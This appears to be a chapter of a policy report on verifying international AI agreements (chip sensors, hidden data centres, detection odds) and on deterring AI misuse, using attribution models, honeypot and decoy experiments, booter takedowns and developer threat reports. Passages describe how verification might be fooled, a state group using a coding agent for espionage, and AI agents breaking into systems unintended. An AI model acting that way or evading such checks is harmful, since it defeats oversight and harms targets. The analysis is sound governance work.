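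Sensors show roughly how much and what kind of work a chip is doing, but not whether the owner has declared the right model. To check that, a verifier could re-run random segments of the declared training on its own secure chips and compare the results. Even then, a measurement error of 5 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide secret work on 5,000 of them, enough for a project that Baker and colleagues would call large.

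### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these devices can reveal a building that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could look for such buildings by checking where random samples of chips are and who owns them, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Chips sold before the checks began would be harder to trace.

The United States has become interested in one part of this idea, location verification, as a way to track exported chips. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) describes a plan to explore features that would show whether advanced chips had reached "countries of concern". In 2026 a House committee passed a bill requiring location tracking for exported chips, and the Senate's defence bill included a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.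 Tracking could help American officials find smuggled chips in China, but Chinese officials would learn nothing from it about American data centres, so it would do little to reassure China.

Satellites can spot large buildings and, with infrared cameras, the heat they give off. They would struggle to find a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Even when they find one, they cannot show what its chips are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore think methods a state can use without its rival's help are good for learning broadly what the rival is doing, but of limited use for checking whether it is following rules about computation. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors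 would have to look for small data centres too.

Physical monitoring could start relatively soon at known sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further by requiring owners to switch off chips if inspectors could not establish that they were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off.

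People working on a forbidden project may report activity that cameras miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person on a forbidden project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent with 287 people but only 18 per cent with a carefully vetted team of 20. Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink these teams. Fully automated AI research, MAIM's main red line, would therefore remove many of the people who could report it.

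Interviews might also expose what people are trying to hide, because a group may find it hard to keep a false story consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the rival's cooperation, and they have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to violations. But other countries may not be able to check what the agencies tell them.

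### How quickly a check would expose a violation

Verification deters a violation only if it is likely to expose it in time. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, says it must be reliable enough to make the expected return from cheating negative. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect a forbidden project in any one month. If the monthly checks are independent, the chance that they detect it within *n* months is

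1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

The table applies this to an invented example in which *d* is 20 per cent. The cheat gains 100 if it finishes undetected. If inspectors detect the project first, other states stop it and the cheat loses 60.

| Time needed for the forbidden step | Chance of detection | Expected return from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 36% | +42 |
| 6 months | 74% | −18 |
| 12 months | 93% | −49 |

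The same inspectors would deter a project that takes a year but not one that takes two months. To deter the shorter project, they would need about a 39 per cent chance of detecting it each month. This supports MIRI's preference for an early red line, such as a limit on gathering chips in large data centres. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers mentions Nick Bostrom's scenario of a breakthrough that takes minutes, hours or days, which monthly inspections would almost certainly miss.

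The formula can also be far too optimistic, because checks often fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a site is hidden so well that inspectors' methods can never detect it, and otherwise they have a 40 per cent chance of finding it each month. Their chance of finding it in the first month is still 20 per cent, but their chance of finding it within a year is only about 50 per cent, not the 93 per cent the formula gives. More inspections of the same kind would barely raise that chance, but another kind of evidence might, which is the main argument for using several layers of verification. For example, a state may need engineers to fool the sensors, and one of those engineers might talk.

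Random checks of stored records are closer to independent verification, because the owner cannot know which records the verifier will choose. But they can expose false records only for traffic that passed through the device.

Open defiance is easier to detect than secret cheating. If a government expels the inspectors, others can presume that it is breaking the agreement, as they do with nuclear weapons. They then have to respond before it builds superintelligence. Even if the present government is honest, a new leader might break the agreement, so an agreement that keeps the government two years from superintelligence protects others much better than one that leaves it two months away.

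### What a state gives away by proving that it complies

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less safe. Ideally, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, each side would prove that it is following the rules while keeping its most important secrets. How close a state could come to this depends on which danger it fears.

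Technology can do most to prevent theft of a model's weights. If a secure facility tests a model and releases only yes-or-no answers, a thousand answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, while the weights of a leading model can be hundreds of gigabytes. Human inspectors who choose each test after seeing the last result would learn more, and they could not forget it. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work because their owners could erase their memories afterwards, but it is unclear when such auditors will be reliable enough.

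A state might still refuse a test that protected its technology perfectly, because even a single answer can alarm a rival. If a test shows that a model can automate AI research, the rival learns the fact most likely to provoke it. In the race models, too, learning that a rival was close behind could make both sides less careful.

Disclosing the locations of data centres could also help an attacker choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both also had missile submarines at sea, so knowing where the bases were was not enough to destroy either side's whole force. An agreement that banned hidden data centres would require a complete list. Supporters of MAIM might welcome such a list, since they want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. However, a government that followed Mazarr's advice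 to protect its AI industry would have to decide whether better information about its rival was worth the added risk of attack.

Monitoring devices such as sensors might contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both sides can examine, limits on what the devices can transmit, and random checks in which the owner takes some of the devices apart. Chips that blocked forbidden work would help with hidden data centres because they could not be used for violations anywhere. But if the chips needed the verifier's regular permission to run, the verifier could shut down its rival's AI. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger.

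Both sides can more easily trust a verification method if they know exactly how it works, but that knowledge also helps a cheater defeat it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret, so that a potential cheater cannot be sure it has defeated them all.

### How near these methods are to use

Harack and colleagues judged what states could verify in 2025 and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

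| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Baker and colleagues think checks on data centres could be possible "within a few years" if states installed specialised monitoring hardware and built a jointly verified data centre for confidential tests. Their estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how fast AI would advance and how secretive states would be, but it also assumes serious effort. They found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in research grants for one leading approach in 2024, which would buy fewer than 140 advanced chips at $30,000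 each.

Researchers have since filled in much of the design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side re-run samples of the declared work on hardware it trusts and compare results with the other, so neither has to trust the other's chips. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on what a basic working system would include. But a post about the design, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, says critics still need to look for flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The tests on one chip and a server tray are encouraging, but a hostile government would have far more money and time to defeat a full system than the researchers had to test its parts.

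The United States and China are discussing much more modest steps. Their channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet operating shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The shared testing methods that Bessent wanted could help the two governments agree on whether a model is dangerous, but would not show either government whether the other had submitted its most capable model or had another one at an undeclared site.

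## Misuse: what models, field experiments and observation show

A company trying to prevent misuse usually does not know which of its users are dangerous, whereas inspectors who check an agreement between states know which governments to watch. A person the company frightens away may also turn to another company's model, so a fall in the misuse of one system does not show that anyone has given up trying to misuse AI.

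### Deterred, blocked or displaced

When a man wants an AI model's help with a fraud, the company that runs the model can block, deter or displace him. It blocks him if the model refuses and he has no other way to commit the fraud. It deters him if he never asks because he expects a refusal or an arrest. It only displaces him if he takes the request to another tool, which leaves his victims no safer.

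| Measure | How it could affect his decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | He expects the attempt to fail | Other models may not refuse |
| Identity checks | He expects the police to be able to find him | Honest users lose some privacy |
| Monitoring | He expects someone to notice and step in | It covers only models that the company runs itself |
| Account bans | He expects to lose access | An account is a small thing to lose |
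| Prosecution | He expects a fine or prison | Police need evidence, a suspect and often another country's help |
| Liability for developers | It affects him only indirectly | It cannot reach developers outside the law's jurisdiction |

In the earlier deterrence calculation, refusals raise the chance that the attempt fails, identity checks and monitoring raise the chance of a response, and bans and prosecution increase what the actor stands to lose. Liability instead gives developers more reason to invest in the other measures, by making them pay for harm done with their models.

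Displacement can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a company's model, and the company starts checking identities. Afterwards, 400 continue, 450 move to another model and 150 give up. Misuse of the company's model has fallen by 60 per cent, but overall misuse has fallen by only 15 per cent.

### How one attacker gives others cover

To punish a misuser, a deterrer has to know who it is. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity at a time, and each privately knows how much it would gain by attacking. The defender then sees a clue, which may point to the wrong party or be a false alarm, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender loses by punishing an innocent party,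 so it punishes only when it is sure enough. A potential attacker compares its gain with the *added* risk of punishment that an attack would bring. If the defender might blame that attacker anyway, the attacker has less to lose by attacking.

Suppose two groups, A and B, leave identical traces and get equally many opportunities to attack. The defender punishes any group it thinks is at least 40 per cent likely to be responsible. If each group attacks at 20 per cent of its opportunities, each is 50 per cent likely to be responsible for any given attack, and both face punishment. Now A becomes more aggressive and attacks at 60 per cent of its opportunities. The chance that B was behind any given attack falls to 25 per cent, so the defender stops punishing B, and B can attack more often without improving its methods.

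The effect limits itself, because B would become a suspect again if it attacked as often as A. Suspicion depends on how often each group attacks relative to the others. Baliga and colleagues therefore found only one equilibrium, whereas in some models of crime waves the same city could settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

Attackers try to make their attacks look like someone else's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence made its cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. Investigators also make honest mistakes. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that were carried out by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

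AI adds another possible explanation for a break-in, since agents like OpenAI's can break into a system without any person intending it. If such accidents become common, people who deliberately direct AI agents at a target will find it easier to pass off their attacks as accidents.

The model is also an argument against watching only the worst offenders. Baliga and colleagues argue that if the United States concentrates on China and Russia, other attackers will become bolder, which will draw suspicion away from China and Russia. The researchers would be extra firm with whichever attackers are most likely to respond to firmness. In AI misuse, these may be traceable amateurs more than the spies officials fear most.

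### When better detection backfires

Better detection usually strengthens deterrence. In the model, a defender benefits from having fewer false alarms, catching more attacks whose culprits it can identify, or catching more attacks of every kind without getting worse at identifying culprits. But it can also benefit from missing an attack it would have blamed on the wrong party.

But better detection can do harm if it reveals more attacks that the defender cannot attribute. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Israel and Saudi Arabia may each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all the Israeli ones look Israeli, while half the Saudi ones look Saudi and half look Israeli. Iran then learns to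 detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi.

1. An attack that looks Saudi used to be Saudi for certain. Now the chance is only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has anything to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are therefore Saudi. Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them drops from 76 to 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating against Israel as well.
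4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran now detects more attacks than before but deters nobody. An AI company could likewise fail to deter misuse if it became better at spotting malicious use but often linked it to the wrong customer.

Defenders can also weaken deterrence by looking for proof. Suppose there is one attacker, which would lose three times as much from punishment as it would gain from an attack. The defender punishes it only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that an alarm is real. An alarm goes off in 75 per cent of attacks, and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker takes 25 per cent of its opportunities. The defender then learns to find a piece of code that proves who was responsible, but it can find this code in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code now seems more likely to be false, so the defender becomes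 reluctant to act on it, and the attacker raises its rate to 33 per cent. A hidden mark in some of an AI model's output could have a similar effect if investigators began to treat its absence as a sign of innocence.

In this model, adding a harsher penalty to the defender's options never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can, because the defender will be tempted to use it whenever it is unsure. Account bans might displace prosecutions in this way. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a company's monitoring flags 90 per cent of malicious users and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million users, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. The company might suspend accounts on such evidence, but no prosecutor could charge anyone on it. If the company then never looks for better evidence, misusers will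 learn that they risk little more than losing an account.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, but most people who consider misusing an AI model can only guess. What a company tells its users about the risk of being caught could therefore matter as much as the actual risk.

### Warnings shown to intruders

Criminologists have tested warnings on real intruders. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers solely to be attacked. Only some of them displayed a warning once an intruder had got in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

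The warning shortened break-ins, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, where offenders carry on but do less in order to lower their risk. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker for computers with high bandwidth, perhaps because these were more useful to the intruders. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) reported more evidence of restrictive deterrence from a similar experiment, which tested whether a surveillance message affected intruders' willingness to type commands.

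The banner appeared only after a break-in, so it could not have prevented the first one. Shorter visits also reduce harm only if the harm takes time. A warning might limit what someone does in a long hacking session with an AI model, but it would come too late if the person needed only one answer.

Another experiment tested whether warning attackers about decoys works even when there are none. In the Tularosa study, professional "red teamers", who attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, spent a day attacking a simulated company network of 50 machines. The researchers added 50 decoys to the network for some participants. The decoys looked like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers also told some participants in each group, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*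 (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants. The table gives the average number of alerts for one well-known kind of attack on the real machines.

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Warning participants about decoys made almost no difference when there were none, but with real decoys the warned group's average was 70 per cent lower than the unwarned group's. This combined effect was only just statistically significant, but several other measures supported it. For example, warned participants aimed twice as many attacks at decoys as unwarned ones did.

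False warnings of deception did influence what some participants believed. One participant, whose network contained no deception, wrote, "This network was filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect such warnings would work better on a real network, where attackers could mistake ordinary faults for traps.

The warning also made people less careful. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, apparently because they went looking for the trick. This would help a defender. On networks with decoys, every participant set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine.

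The study could not show whether a warning would persuade anyone not to attack, because the participants had taken on the job of attacking the network and risked nothing by doing it. It is better evidence about slowing attackers down than about deterring them altogether.

AI companies could run a more direct test by showing a warning to a random half of the users who make a suspicious request, then comparing how many in each half try again. No company appears to have published results from such a test. Even with those results, a company could not tell whether users who stopped had given up or moved to another model.

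### Police action against people who sell attacks

Displacement is easier to see in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Attacks increase during school holidays, which suggests many customers are young. Like some AI services, booters let people do harm they may lack the skill to do themselves.

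*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the long-term trend and the season. It found five significant drops between June 2016 and April 2019, and each coincided with an action by the police, a court or a website.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
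| A court sentences a British teenager over a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police in several countries shut down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Other police actions also happened around the same time as the Mirai sentencing. But differences between countries suggest that police action had an effect. After police closed Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, which rarely extradites suspects.

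After that operation, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led it, rose by 146 per cent for four weeks. The researchers think these were reprisals.

Some customers moved to other sellers. The FBI's operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. One of the closed booters returned in March under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using traffic data from internet providers and also found only a temporary fall in attacks. Police seized around 60 domains in further operations in December 2022 and May 2023. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) reports that booters again recovered quickly, though it also reports lasting disruption.

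However, displacement to the remaining booters was far from complete, since the total number of attacks fell by a third for ten weeks. Even small obstacles seem to discourage casual customers. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large booter, which found that after PayPal began closing booters' accounts, only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to another seller, but the figure gives some reason to hope that identity or payment checks would reduce AI misuse.

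Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach, buying Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018. The adverts appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, and warned that such attacks were illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets had grown about 60 per cent as fast as attacks on American targets, relative to their starting levels. While the adverts ran, growth stopped in Britain and sped up by more than a quarter in the United States. Attacks on British targets began to rise again after August.

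This comparison involves only two countries and assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets, but it is some of the best evidence that a warning can prevent misuse. The adverts reached people who were still thinking about buying an attack, while the banner in Maimon and colleagues' experiments reached people who had already broken in. An AI company could likewise warn users before they make a dangerous request. Such warnings could be overused, and Collins (2019), in an account of the research for Cambridge University, notes that targeted messages raise questions about police accountability for them.

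The booter market may be unusually easy to disrupt. In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues called it "vulnerable" and described successful interventions as unusual. They pointed out that running the servers is tedious, low-status work. Someone who downloads an AI model does not need a seller to keep a server running, so police have no equivalent service to shut down.

### Certainty and severity

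The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Making long prison sentences even longer adds little deterrence. Potential offenders do not seem to treat a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 alike, even though the expected loss is the same.

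The booter study is consistent with this, although it has too few cases to test it. Two sentencings coincided with falls in attacks, and neither sent anyone to prison, though one defendant had to pay $8.6 million. Attacks did not fall significantly after a British court sentenced another booter's operator to 24 months in April 2017. Collier and colleagues found that widely reported court cases had no consistent effect. Booter operators interviewed in 2014, before most of the police action, were not worried about being caught.

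Certain punishment is hard to achieve for AI misuse because the misuse must be detected, the person identified and charges brought. If a company notices half of all serious misuse, can identify the person in 40 per cent of those cases, and the police bring charges in 10 per cent of the cases where the person is identified, the chance of prosecution is 2 per cent. Doubling any one of these three figures would double that chance. Doubling the sentence would raise the expected punishment by just as much, but Nagin's review suggests that it would deter fewer people.

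If a company secretly became twice as good at catching misusers, it would block more of them but wouldn't deter any more until potential misusers heard about it. Publishing cases could therefore help deterrence, although it might also show misusers which methods to avoid.

### What happens after a ban

Most of what outsiders know about AI misuse comes from the developers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that, since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. This total is weak evidence about deterrence, because it would rise if misuse became more common or if OpenAI became better at finding it.

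Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

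The bans blocked those accounts, but Anthropic's report could not show whether the group had given up, returned or moved to another model. The possibility of monitoring had not deterred the group from using an American company's product. It may have thought detection unlikely, or thought the product so much better than the alternatives that the risk was worth taking. Losing access could have set the group back for a while if it had chosen the product for its quality. If it had misjudged the risk, the exposure might make it more careful but no less active.

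Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. It also had mixed motives, since a company gains by showing that it catches spies but loses if customers conclude that its product is dangerous. Because developers can report only the misuse they notice, their published cases probably over-represent misusers who were careless or operated on a large scale.

Legal action sometimes reveals more about how misusers react. Microsoft sued a group it accused of selling illicit access to its AI services, and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that some members blamed each other after the seizure. This suggests that losing anonymity frightened them more than a ban would have, but the account comes from the company suing them and doesn't show that they stopped. Criminal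 cases are also starting to appear. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used generative AI to create malicious software.

Nobody seems to have a view of AI misuse as broad as researchers have of booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of the later takedowns, combined millions of attack records with data on visits to the seized websites and conversations on underground forums and Telegram, so the researchers could look for customers who moved from one seller to another. An AI company sees only its own logs, and no company sees what people do with a model on their own computers. Developers could learn more by sharing information about banned users, but someone wrongly banned by one company might then lose access to the other companies' models too.

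### How long refusals can hold

A refusal stops a determined misuser only until a comparable model is available elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January could appear in an open-weight one between May and August.

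Whether this delay prevents an attack depends on how much the attacker would lose by waiting. Suppose a successful attack today is worth 100 to a criminal. If he tries it on a closed model, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will stop him and help the police impose a penalty of 60, so trying is worth 20 on average. Assume that if he waits for an open-weight model, he will succeed without being caught.

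| Value lost for each month of waiting | Value after 4 months | Value after 7 months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 65 | Wait |
| 15 | 40 | 0 | Depends on the delay |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Try now |

A more severe penalty would deter the impatient criminal in the last row, but the patient one in the first row would not have used the closed model anyway. The company would see no attempt from him and might count him as deterred, although he had only postponed the attack.

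The delay can still be valuable, because software companies might use it to find and fix the flaws that a new model could exploit. The attack would then be worth less by the time the criminal could carry it out. Delay helps less with dangers that defenders cannot fix within months, such as a lack of vaccines against a new pathogen. The institute's estimate also covers only cyber tasks, so the delay could be longer or shorter in biology. Many criminals may lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, which would give defenders more time, unless someone sold them access to one.

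### Spies, criminals and ideologues

A measure can deter one kind of misuser but not another. Someone who commits fraud for money may stop if identity checks and lost accounts make it unprofitable. A government hacker has little to fear from foreign police while he stays at home, but his employers may care about exposure, sanctions or retaliation against their country. Punishment could even attract an ideologue who wants publicity, so deterring him would require convincing him that he would fail.

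Most of the experiments and police data concern frequent crimes by people who were not trying to kill anyone. A fall of a third in denial-of-service attacks is a success because each attack does limited harm, but the same fall would be much less reassuring for biological weapons. Suppose ten groups a year tried to make one with the help of AI, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 40 per cent. If deterrence persuaded three of the ten to give up, the chance would still be 30 per cent, and those three might well be the least capable. Halving each group's chance of success would do more, cutting the overall chance to 22 per cent even if all ten still tried.
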